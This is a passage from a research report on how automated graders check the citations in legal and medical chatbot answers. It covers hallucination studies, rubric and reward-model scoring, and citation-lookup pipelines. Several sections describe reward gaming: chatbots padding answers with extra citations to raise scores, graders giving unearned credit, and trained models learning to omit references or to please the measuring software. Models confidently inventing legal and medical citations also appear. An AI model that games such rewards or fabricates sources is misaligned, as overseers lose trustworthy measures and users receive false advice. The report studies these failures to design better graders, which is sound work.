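Magesh and colleagues separate these questions in their study of commercial legal research tools. They first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then marked whether each correct answer was properly supported, misgrounded or missing sources for key claims. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was either incorrect or misgrounded. Counting only invented cases would be too narrow, because a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never be marked as hallucinating.

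"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" tested three tools that search legal databases before answering, using 202 legal questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of their answers, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%. GPT-4, tested without a search tool, hallucinated more often than all three. The tests ran from March to May 2024, so the rates may not describe the current versions of these products.

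The examples are more durable than the rates, because they show which mistakes a grader has to look for:

- Reversed outcomes. Westlaw's tool described the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as establishing a rule about collateral when the Court had held the opposite.
- Confusing a party with the court. The same tool reported that an appeals court had found part of a federal statute unconstitutional. A defendant had argued this, and the court had rejected the argument.
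- Confusing one court with another. The tool credited the full Ninth Circuit with the ruling of a three-judge panel that the full court had in fact overruled.

In all three, the relevant words may well appear in the opinion, so searching for them wouldn't expose the mistake. The grader has to work out who is speaking and what the court decided. Language models can do some of this. According to *Is this Citation on Point?*, they catch nearly every citation to the wrong case but often accept the wrong page of the right case, because the page covers the same topic.

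People don't always agree on these judgments either. When a fourth expert re-marked 48 answers from the study by Magesh and colleagues, the final label matched the original for 41. An automated grader that disagreed with a lawyer on one answer in seven would do about as well as a second lawyer.

### What courts do about it

US courts punish lawyers for false quotations and descriptions as well as for invented cases. In *Fivehouse*, the court found that the lawyer, Renfer, had acted knowingly and had not been open about using AI. It limited the penalty to a public reprimand because he had already suffered professionally. The Justice Department fired him, according to news reports cited in the ruling.

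Elrod ordered the lawyer in *Fletcher* to pay $2,500 and observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the lawyer in the Delaware case also had to pay $2,500. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

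UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 federal cases involving AI hallucinations in the first quarter of 2026. The count includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it probably under-represents false descriptions of real cases, which are harder to spot than nonexistent ones.

### Is it still good law, and does it bind this court?

A decision can support a claim and still be useless because a later court overruled it or a legislature changed the statute. Lawyers check for this with a citator such as Westlaw's KeyCite, a database that records how later decisions treated a case. Software can read a citator's warning flags, but it also has to determine whether the later court rejected the part of the decision that the answer relies on.

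A grader must check whether the rule stated in an answer is still law, as well as whether the cited case has been overturned. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer in which Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. The answer used it to support a test for abortion laws that came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A citator search on *Reynolds* would have found nothing wrong. In another answer, the tool described a California rule on searching cars as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had abolished it.

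The grader also has to know which courts bind which. A federal trial court in Texas must follow the Supreme Court and the Fifth Circuit, so it would have to follow both *Fox* and *Lewis*. *Berg* is presented as a Sixth Circuit decision, so a Texas judge could ignore it even if it were real. A program can store this hierarchy in a table, but it can't apply the table without the user's location. The tenant's question in RewardHackBench didn't specify a state, so a grader couldn't have completed this check for any state's case.

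Statutes and regulations raise the same problem, because their text changes. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions they wrote about pairs of European Union legal acts, where one act repeals, extends, corrects or otherwise affects the other. They gave the questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 120B.

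The models answered from memory, then with the two acts provided, and then with versions of the acts that changed details such as when a rule took effect, whom it covered or which act took priority. Although the instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading, the models still tended to rely on the altered text over their memory, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. In comparable tests on medicine, verified sources reliably helped the models. In law, the models had trouble telling useful sources from misleading ones.

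It is debatable how much of this is a failing. A model given an official-looking regulation has good reason to rely on the date printed on it, particularly since what it learned in training may be outdated. The models were also answering questions, not grading answers. But the result suggests that a grader won't reliably detect a superseded version of a statute in its database, so developers would have to supply the version in force on the relevant date.

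*Citation Grounding* checks a chatbot's statute citations against a network of references extracted from 100.8 million Ukrainian court decisions, to catch invented statutes, repealed provisions and citations from the wrong jurisdiction. The check requires no legal reasoning from a language model, but a network built from past decisions may be slow to reflect a new law or a recent repeal.

### Does the answer admit what it couldn't establish?

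The Texas answer opens with "You have strong grounds to appeal", which has no citation. The chatbot can't know this because it hasn't seen the judge's order, and the lawyer didn't say how the judge calculated the fees. The chatbot could have given a better answer by saying that *Fox* may allow her to challenge the amount, depending on the calculation, and that it found no authority for the claim that the judge should have stepped aside.

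The grader has to divide the answer into separate claims, including those without citations, and compare how confidently each is stated with the evidence for it. *L-MARS*, a legal question-answering system, runs this kind of claim-by-claim audit on cited sources, using a checking model from a different family than the answering model. A general disclaimer at the end of an answer shouldn't earn credit, because the lawyer can't tell from it which citations to distrust.

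Models rarely express doubt unprompted. Chen and colleagues looked at answers that scored 40 or less on tasks that required naming a case or citation, and counted how many gave a specific authority instead of expressing doubt. The share was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for the other, GPT-5 mini. Telling the models to abstain when unsure somewhat reduced confident fabrication but didn't make the citations more accurate.

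A grader that rewards abstention must also track how often answers are useful. In the 2024 tests, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions. But Lexis+ AI gave an accurate, supported answer 65% of the time, compared with only 19% for Ask Practical Law AI, because 62% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were refusals or lacked sources. Excluding such incomplete answers for both tools, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% of its answers and Ask Practical Law AI in nearly half.

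### Turning six checks into a score

A grader used in training has to combine these results into one number. A chatbot can raise the obvious score, the share of citations that pass every check, by adding good citations without fixing the bad ones. The Texas answer scores zero because each of its three citations fails a check. If the chatbot adds three real and relevant cases, the score rises to 50%, although the lawyer still receives the same three errors.

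Subtracting points for each failed citation would remove this incentive. The penalty should depend on how much harm the error could do, because a wrong page number wastes a few minutes, while misreporting who won could lead to a hopeless appeal. A citation that the grader can't find in any database should probably lose fewer points than one it has shown to be false. Otherwise, training would discourage the chatbot from citing real decisions that are missing from the grader's databases.

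## What must a grader of medical advice check?

A grader of medical advice has to find and read the cited trials, then judge how strong the evidence is and whether it applies to the person asking. In legal advice, finding and reading a cited court decision can settle a lot, because the decision is law once a court issues it. PubMed can confirm that a journal published a trial, but publication doesn't give the trial that authority, and it may be small, badly run, out of date or about a different kind of patient.

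Few automated graders make all of these checks. Many mark answers against a list of criteria from doctors and will miss an invented reference unless a criterion covers it. Graders that read the cited sources can catch invented references but can still accept a real trial that doesn't apply to the patient.

### A real trial and the wrong patient

Suppose a 70-year-old woman in Spain has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. She weighs 72 kg and has weak kidneys, with a creatinine clearance (a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood) of 20 ml per minute. She gives a chatbot these details and asks how much apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, she should take. It answers:

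> Take 5 mg twice a day. In a trial of 18,201 patients with atrial fibrillation, this dose prevented more strokes than warfarin and caused less bleeding. Granger et al., "Apixaban versus Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation," *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2011.

The answer is hypothetical, but it correctly reports the result of a real trial. However, the trial excluded anyone with a clearance below 25, so this woman could not have joined it. European prescribing information recommends 2.5 mg twice a day for patients with a clearance between 15 and 29. The chatbot told her to take double that dose of a drug whose main danger is bleeding.

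The US label halves the dose only for patients who meet two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having high blood creatinine. She meets only the third, so the standard US dose for her would be 5 mg. A grader therefore needs to know her country to judge the dose, much as it needed the tenant's state in the eviction example. The trial is poor evidence for her in either country.

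*When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) lists three questions to ask about a medical source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The apixaban answer cites a source that exists and arguably supports the claim, but is not adequate for the user's situation.

### Finding the paper is only the start

A grader must first check that each cited reference exists, because early chatbots often fabricated them. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers and searched three databases for the 115 references it gave. According to *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, which collects the results of six such studies, 47% of those references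 were fabricated, as were 51% of the 732 references across all six studies.

*Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, reports that peer-reviewed papers contain invented references at scale and that the rate is accelerating. A grader therefore has to find the cited work, because a citation in another paper doesn't prove that the work exists.

The grader must also look for a retraction notice, because a search will still find retracted papers such as Andrew Wakefield's on autism. Software can check for this wherever the index records retractions.

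A grader must also judge how strong a paper's evidence is, which is harder. A randomised trial of 18,000 people is much stronger evidence about a drug than a report on three patients, although PubMed lists both. Counting sources can also mislead, because ten web pages may all repeat one small trial. Peng and Feng point out that corroboration requires independent evidence, and that several AI answers may agree only because they drew on the same sources.

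Guidelines are supposed to spare doctors this weighing, but professional bodies revise them. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a system that keeps the guidelines outside the language model, so that updates take effect immediately. The system turns each guideline into a checklist and checks one item at a time. Medical experts choose the guideline because the language model was poor at suggesting the right one.

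A separate store of guidelines only helps if it is complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether generative judges notice that a document is out of date when the record they consult omits its replacement. The judges caught fewer outdated documents both when the record wrongly listed the document as in force and when the record stated only that it contained no replacement, which was true. A medical grader could likewise mistake a missing update for proof that an old guideline still applies.

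### Checking each statement against its source

SourceCheckup, a system from Stanford University, automates the question of support. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by its developers, describes how it works:

1. The system generates medical questions based on Mayo Clinic web pages, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and Reddit's r/AskDocs forum.
2. A chatbot answers each question and lists its sources.
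3. The system splits the answer into separate statements.
4. GPT-4 compares each statement with the listed sources. The statement counts as supported if at least one of them backs it.

The developers tested five language models on 1,200 questions, which produced over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The best model, GPT-4 with web search, left about 30% of its statements unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Gemini Pro did worst, with only about 10% of its answers fully supported. Four of the five models also gave a significant proportion of web addresses that didn't work. GPT-4 with web search avoided that problem, but a working link evidently doesn't guarantee that the source supports the statement.

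Answers to questions from Reddit, which patients asked in their own words, had the least reliable sourcing. The cited sources fully supported only 30% of the answers that GPT-4 with web search gave to these questions. These models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

To test the checker, physicians reviewed hundreds of statements and their sources. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. A model no more accurate than a single physician could get this result, because a consensus cancels out some individual mistakes. Suppose three physicians and a model are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Any two of the physicians will agree with each other 82% of the time, but the model will agree with the majority of the three about 88% of the time.

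In one of the errors, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules with a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but its source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and need less of it. The mismatch was visible because the answer and the source named different types of machine.

The error in the apixaban answer is harder to catch this way. The answer's claim about strokes and bleeding matches the trial. "Take 5 mg twice a day" also seems to match the trial's dose, unless the checker remembers that the instruction is for a woman with weak kidneys. A system that splits an answer into statements has to attach the patient's details to each one, or it can miss that the advice is wrong for her.

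A grader that accepts support from any listed source will also pass a claim attached to the wrong trial, as long as the answer lists a suitable one elsewhere. A stricter grader would check each claim against the source attached to it.

### What a doctor's rubric covers

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 marking criteria from 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. A model grader, GPT-4.1, checks whether the chatbot's reply meets each criterion.

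Some criteria earn points and others lose them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula:

score = points for all the criteria met, including negative ones / total of the positive points available

The hypothetical rubric below applies this to the apixaban answer. "Met" on the last line means the answer made the mistake.

| Criterion | Points | Apixaban answer |
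|---|---|---|
| Gives a specific dose and schedule | +5 | Met |
| Explains that the drug lowers the risk of stroke | +4 | Met |
| Says that weak kidneys affect the dose | +6 | Not met |
| Recommends 5 mg twice a day | −8 | Met |

The answer scores (5 + 4 − 8)/15, or 7%. It would score 60% if the doctor had left out the last criterion, and 100% if the doctor had left out both of the last two. So a rubric can catch the wrong dose effectively, but only if its author thought to account for kidney function.

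If the chatbot had cited an invented trial instead of the real one, the four verdicts would have been the same, and so would the score. Adding a criterion such as "supports the dose with a published trial (+3)" would make matters worse, because a grader that reads only the reply would probably give the invented trial full credit. A criterion that subtracts points for "citing a study that does not exist" would target the right error, but this grader has no way to check whether a study exists.

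*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classifies 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria as checks that something is present and 22.5% as checks that something is absent. Adding material to an answer can therefore raise its score in many ways, while a false addition lowers the score only if it triggers a penalty.

The grader can also give credit for content that isn't there. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls this "vacuous credit" and reports it in judges that score answers during training. For example, a judge might mark the kidney criterion as met because the answer mentions bleeding and sounds careful. The study's remedy includes explicit checks for the required information or action, and models trained this way did better on medical tasks than models trained with fixed rubrics.

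### How well the grader agrees with doctors

The usual measure of agreement is macro F1, which averages a grader's performance on criteria that physicians marked as met and on those they marked as not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) gives GPT-4.1's score as 0.709, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

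*MeditronFO* (2026) tested another grader, the open model Gemma 4 31B, on the same data. Gemma scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians. This comparison is fairer than SourceCheckup's because the researchers scored both the model and each physician against individual physicians' labels.

These results cover only HealthBench's consensus criteria, which are broad and apply to many conversations. A rule about one patient's kidneys would belong to the criteria a doctor wrote for a single conversation, and Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on those. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 was stricter than a physician-aligned judge, marking fewer criteria as met for every model. The same answer can therefore earn quite different scores from different graders, and *MeditronFO* warns that no single adjustment would correct for this.

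A grader can also agree with doctors on every criterion and still miss an error that no criterion mentions. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) uses a language model to insert hallucinations into medical answers, grades the original and altered versions separately, and treats the results as evidence of blind spots in medical evaluation. Its HealthBench grader considers one criterion at a time, so it isn't required to check whether anything else in the answer is false.

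The study also covers *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, which uses conversations between physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians. At least three physicians write and revise each rubric over three phases, which should reduce omissions. The tasks include medical research, where users are especially likely to need references. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 outperforms doctors on the benchmark even when the doctors have unlimited time and web access. This is evidence that the model's answers contain what the physicians wanted, but it is evidence about the references only where the rubrics cover them and the grader can check them.

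### Reward models that learn from doctors

A developer could avoid writing rubrics by training a reward model on doctors' choices between answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied 26,804 such choices by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could check whether the clinician had preferred the answer they rated as safer.

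| Rating of the preferred answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Equal | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The table supports a milder conclusion, because clinicians very rarely preferred the answer they had rated as less safe. In many comparisons they saw no difference in safety and must have chosen for some other reason. A convincing reference could influence those choices, but the study didn't examine citations.

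Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call "surface" features, together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than the two safety ratings did. Completeness doesn't fit that label well, since leaving out a warning about kidneys could be dangerous.

Doctors may also fail to check the sources they see. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied physicians using an AI adviser that displayed citations, and warns that citations meant to encourage scrutiny can become a substitute for it. The study had no version without citations, so it can't isolate their effect. If the warning is right, though, a reward model trained on doctors' choices would learn some of the same preference for answers with unchecked citations as one trained on the public's choices.

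Existing preference models don't always learn what doctors prefer. *CLR-voyance* (2026) compared off-the-shelf preference models with clinicians on hospital cases. In one group of spine cases, clinicians chose the study's own model over a competitor in 85.6% of the comparisons with a clear winner. All but one of the preference models agreed with the clinicians less than 15% of the time. Always choosing the competitor would have produced 14.4% agreement, so most of the preference models must have favoured the competitor almost every time. Agreement was much higher on obesity cases, at 72% to 80%.

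*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes a system that records what a clinician does after rejecting an AI recommendation and treats that action as the better answer. The system gives more weight to clinicians with more relevant skill, and adds the patient's outcome when it becomes known. A reward model trained on these records could learn that a standard dose is wrong for a patient with weak kidneys. But the records are about treatments, so the model would learn little about whether a cited trial exists.

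No published test appears to have measured how scalar reward models' scores change when invented references are added to medically sound answers. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on medical questions with images, scores accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. None of these criteria is specifically about citations.

The closest experiment covers scientific questions in general and uses four generative judges. Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair without changing the answer's text. Wrong years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title linked to a different paper, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for only two judges.

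The judges gave lower scores to answers with damaged references, but wrong links lowered the scores much less. The judges also penalised wrong past years more than future ones, although a paper can't have appeared in the future. A reference to an invented medical trial with a sensible title and a plausible year has none of the damage that lowered the scores most.

### Which grader would catch the wrong dose?

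The table shows what each kind of grader could be expected to catch in the apixaban answer, given the information it has. Nobody has tested these predictions by running the answer through each kind.

| What the grader has | Invented trial | Real trial, wrong patient |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | Only if the reference looks wrong | Only if the model remembers the dosing rule |
| Rubric that doesn't mention kidneys or sources | No | No |
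| Rubric with the kidney criteria | No | Yes |
| Trial's abstract | Yes, when no such trial turns up | Probably not |
| Full paper and the patient's details | Yes, when no such trial turns up | Yes, if it compares the two |

A large language model might well remember the dosing rule in this case, because apixaban is a common drug.

The abstract gives the dose, the number of patients and the main results, but not the limit on kidney function. That limit is in the methods section, so the grader needs the full paper, which is often behind a paywall. The grader must then compare the types of patients the study excluded with what the woman said about herself. If she had not mentioned her kidneys, a good answer would have asked about them before giving a dose, and the grader should reward that question.

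The grader could also catch the dangerous dose by checking the European prescribing information instead of the trial. But a grader that checked only the prescribing information would pass an answer that recommended the correct 2.5 mg and cited the same trial as proof, even though the trial excluded patients like her.

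## How reliable is a grader that looks up the sources?

A grader that looks up each citation catches most invented sources, but it also rejects a fair number of real ones. On a hard sample, the checker that Naboulsi built for his study of fabrication flagged 78% of the invented citations, and 22% of the citations it flagged were real. The checker didn't test whether real sources supported the claims attached to them. A different grader, which reads the cited documents, agreed with people about 88% of the time on whether the sources supported the claims.

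Error rates like these are tolerable when many citations are fake. When few are, most of the flags land on real sources.

### From citation to verdict

Naboulsi's checker works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the citations from each answer. It found 40,840 in 43,200 answers.
2. A program searches for each citation in Crossref, OpenAlex and PubMed, which index scholarly work, and in CourtListener for case law. It labels the citation real, fabricated or unverifiable.
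3. A second language model, with web search, re-examines every citation that the program didn't label real. It can run up to three searches for each.
4. A rule combines the verdicts. If the second model decides that the citation is real or fabricated, that decision stands. If it can't decide, the program's label stands.

The program also searches the web because databases have gaps, the same reason *CiteAudit* (2026) gives for adding search agents to a citation checker. The gaps are worst in law, so if the program can't find a case in CourtListener, it labels the case unverifiable rather than fabricated.

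A checker also needs a rule for citations that are partly wrong. Naboulsi counts a citation to an existing paper as real even if it misspells an author or gives the wrong year, because a reader can still find the paper, but counts it as fabricated if it pairs a real title with a different paper's authors.

### How often the checker was right

Naboulsi first labelled 50 citations by hand and compared his labels with the checker's. The database search alone agreed with him on 46%, and the full pipeline agreed on 96%. But 88% of the citations were real, so a checker that called every citation real would have agreed with him on 88%.

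He then labelled 150 more, from a sample with many more fabrications. Weighted to match the full collection, the pipeline's accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real. It flagged 57 of the 73 fabrications (78% recall), and 78% of its flags were right (precision).

Accuracy depended heavily on how the pipeline reached its verdict.

| Route to the verdict | Hand-checked | Correct |
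|---|---|---|
| Database match, accepted as real | 20 | 60% |
| No database match, but web search says real | 45 | 96% |
| Web search says fabricated | 60 | 80% |

A fabricated citation can still match a database entry, because a loose match can pair it with a similar real paper. Of the 20 matched citations, 8 were fabricated, which is half of the 16 fabrications the pipeline missed.

Naboulsi had the web-search model re-examine 6,852 of the database matches, and the model removed the "real" label from 29.5% of them. Among answers that cite sources, this correction raised the share with an invented source from 51% to 56%. The correction must also have introduced some errors, because the model is wrong about one time in five when it calls a citation fabricated.

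Naboulsi made all the hand labels himself, without seeing the web-search model's verdicts. Nobody else labelled the same citations, so it is unknown how often a second person would disagree with him.

### The checker changed during the run

The web-search model became stricter partway through the study, labeling 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500. It also skipped the search more often in that second stretch, when 13% of citations had no recorded look-up, up from under 2%. Searching returned to normal for the last 7,980 citations, but the share labeled fabricated remained high, at 50%.

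The mix of models, questions and prompts was nearly the same throughout, so the change came from the checker. Naboulsi doesn't know what caused it. When he re-ran 500 citations from the first two stretches with identical prompts, about one verdict in six changed. In training, a chatbot's penalties would have risen for reasons unrelated to its citations.

Access to sources caused other problems. Among the re-examined database matches, the model couldn't verify 3.6% of medical citations and 2.2% of academic ones. In at least 27 of the 101 unverified medical cases, it reported that a website had refused access. These rates are low, but the citations were probably easier to find than most because a database had already matched them all.

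In law, the model seems to have had the opposite problem and accepted citations too easily. It had no access to CourtListener, and it judged nearly half of the legal citations after a single search, calling 90% of those real. One search can confirm that a case with the right name exists without confirming that the volume and page number belong to it. Naboulsi warns that he may have undercounted fabricated legal citations for this reason.

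The study found no misgrounded citations because the checker had no way to record them. The prompt told it not to judge whether the source supported the claim, and "misgrounded" wasn't one of its possible verdicts.

### A grader that reads the source

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for misgrounding directly. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding. In each conversation, a chatbot answers an opening question and two follow-ups, and is told to cite a source for its factual claims.

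For every subject except coding, the grader splits the answers into single claims, each with its citation. It then searches the web in up to five rounds, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. A language model uses these passages to check whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails.

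In one example, a chatbot cited the real paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It correctly called the questions challenging but added that they cover "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas the paper says that the answers should not change over time. A checker that looked only for the title would have passed this citation.

To validate the grader, two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. This took them around ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first.

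| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Full-text grader with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an older method that reads search snippets, with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Reading the full text helped the grader judge whether a source supports a claim, but the gain over the OpenAI model was only about four claims. In law, an annotator reviewed 100 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 94% on whether the source exists and 86% on whether it supports the claim. These rates may be slightly high, because people who see a verdict first can be inclined to accept it.

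Some of the grader's mistakes were pedantic. It rejected a real physics-education article because the citation gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a real Fifth Circuit case, *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, because its web search couldn't confirm the volume and page number. More worryingly, it accepted a trademark decision as support for a general rule about puns that the court never stated.

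For research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the cited source doesn't exist and how often it doesn't fully support the claim. A claim that fails the first check also fails the second, so subtracting the first rate from the second gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't fully support them.

| Chatbot | Source doesn't exist as cited | Real source, claim not fully supported |
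|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 22.5% |

Web search removed most of the bad references from both chatbots' answers. It halved misgrounding in Claude but left it almost unchanged in GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that the chatbots couldn't open many of the PDFs they found, and that Claude did better because it cited more encyclopedia-style pages and fewer research papers than GPT-5.2.

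The last column probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the grader counts partial support as failure and may miss a supporting passage outside the 1,500 words it keeps. These chatbots date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even if a quarter of the misgrounding verdicts were wrong, a checker that tested only whether the cited source exists would miss most of the bad citations from either chatbot with web search.

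### When most citations are real

How far to trust a flag depends on how common fake citations are, as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader flags 78% of fake citations, like Naboulsi's, and also flags 10% of real ones. The second figure is its false-alarm rate. If a share *p* of citations are fake, the share of flags that are right is:

0.78p / (0.78p + 0.10(1 − p))

The table applies this to 1,000 citations. The middle row uses the 6.57% rate that the Princeton study found for GPT-5.1 in legal drafting.

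| Share of citations that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real citations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 234 | 70 | 77% |
| 6.57% | 51 | 93 | 35% |
| 3% | 23 | 97 | 19% |

The grader is equally good in all three rows. At 3%, a lawyer who followed up every flag would find four real cases for each fake one.

The 10% false-alarm rate is an assumption and may be too low. In Naboulsi's hard sample, which he chose to contain difficult cases, the checker flagged 16 of the 77 citations that weren't fabricated, or 21%. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science references, tested 13 checking tools and found false-alarm rates from 4.3% to 70.2%. Tools that searched in several steps caught more fabricated references but also raised more false alarms.

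When few citations are fabricated, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more fakes. If 3% of citations are fake and a grader caught all of them but kept the 10% false-alarm rate, only 24% of the citations it flagged would be fake. Keeping recall at 78% and cutting the false-alarm rate to 4.3% would raise that share to 36%. *HALLMARK* also identifies false alarms as the main obstacle to using these tools, and concludes that people still need to review the results.

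Fake citations can be far rarer than 3%. According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and confirmed 100 fake citations in 53 of them. If each paper had 40 references, about one reference in 1,900 was fake. GPTZero may have missed some fakes, but at that rate a grader with a 10% false-alarm rate would raise about 250 false alarms for each fake it caught.

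*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) rechecked 75 citations that a database pipeline had flagged as hallucinated and found that 8 were real. About 11% of those flags were wrong, but this figure doesn't give the pipeline's false-alarm rate, which is the share of real citations it flags. The same pipeline would have a larger share of wrong flags in a collection where fewer of the citations were fake.

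### Using the checks as a reward

False alarms do less harm in training. Suppose each citation that passes the grader earns one point and each one that fails loses two. With the error rates above, a real citation earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points on average, and a fake one earns 0.22 − 1.56 = −1.34. Real citations score higher on average however rare the fakes are, so training still favors them.

This no longer holds when the grader's errors concentrate on certain sources. Under the same scoring, a real citation gets a negative score on average if the grader rejects it more than a third of the time. *HALLMARK* reports that most language models flag too many papers published after their training data ends. A chatbot trained with such a grader could learn to avoid new research, which is a serious fault in medicine.

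Early rewards for citations avoided the look-up problem by giving the chatbot its sources. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, gave Llama 2 7B five retrieved passages per question and rewarded three things:

- Correctness: the answer includes the key facts.
- Citation recall: the passages cited for each sentence support it.
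- Citation precision: each cited passage helps to support its sentence.

The two citation rewards are recall, which falls when a model cites too little, and precision, which falls when it pads its answers with citations. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions, recall rose from 50% to 61% and precision from 46% to 60%. But the same software supplied the rewards and measured the results, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to score well on that software rather than to cite better.

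Rewarding citations alone made the answers worse. When the researchers dropped the correctness reward, the share of correct items the model found on questions that call for a list fell from 17.5% to 12.6%. They also inspected 30 answers from their best model and found that nearly two-thirds of the citation errors came from misreading the passages. Most of the rest were irrelevant citations.

Later work added rewards for refusing and for relevance. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) gave half a point for a correct statement and added or subtracted another half depending on its citation. It also rewarded refusals when the passages didn't contain the answer. The combined score for correctness, citations and refusals rose by an average of 11.5 points in models that reason before answering and 7.0 in ordinary ones. But the ordinary version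 of Llama 3.1 8B went from answering at most 4% of questions to answering all of them, including those it should have refused.

In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to draft an answer, label each citation as correct, mismatched or irrelevant, and then revise. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, their best model scored 84.9 on a citation measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 81.5 for the strongest earlier method. Correctness also improved slightly. The citation gain is more convincing because a different model from the one used in training measured the citations.

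### Rewarding citations that exist

None of those models had to recall a source from memory. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford student project from 2026, trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this, using a program that looks up each reference in Crossref and OpenAlex. If an answer has *N* references, the reward is:

(real − 2 × fake) / N − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

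An answer with no references scores −1.

On 40 medical questions, with four answers to each, the share of references that were fake fell modestly, from 85.5% to 76.7%. The untrained 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did better, at 68.5%.

Goyal gave answers with no references a score of −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by citing nothing, but that penalty is too small. An answer with two real references out of eight scores (2 − 12)/8 = −1.25, so deleting all eight would raise its score. Including references scores better than omitting them only when more than about a third are real, and even after training the average was 23%. The model still cited between seven and eight references per answer, perhaps because it rarely or never tried an answer without them. A more capable model, or one trained for longer, might learn to omit them. It is debatable whether that should count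 as cheating, since a patient may be better off with no references than with mostly fake ones.

A milder version is to cite only a few safe sources. Before training, answers with a positive score averaged 2.5 references, compared with 7.2 across all answers. After training, positive-scoring answers averaged 7.5, which Goyal takes as evidence that the model was earning its score legitimately. But this comparison is very weak evidence, because only about three of the 160 answers scored above zero before training and four did afterwards.

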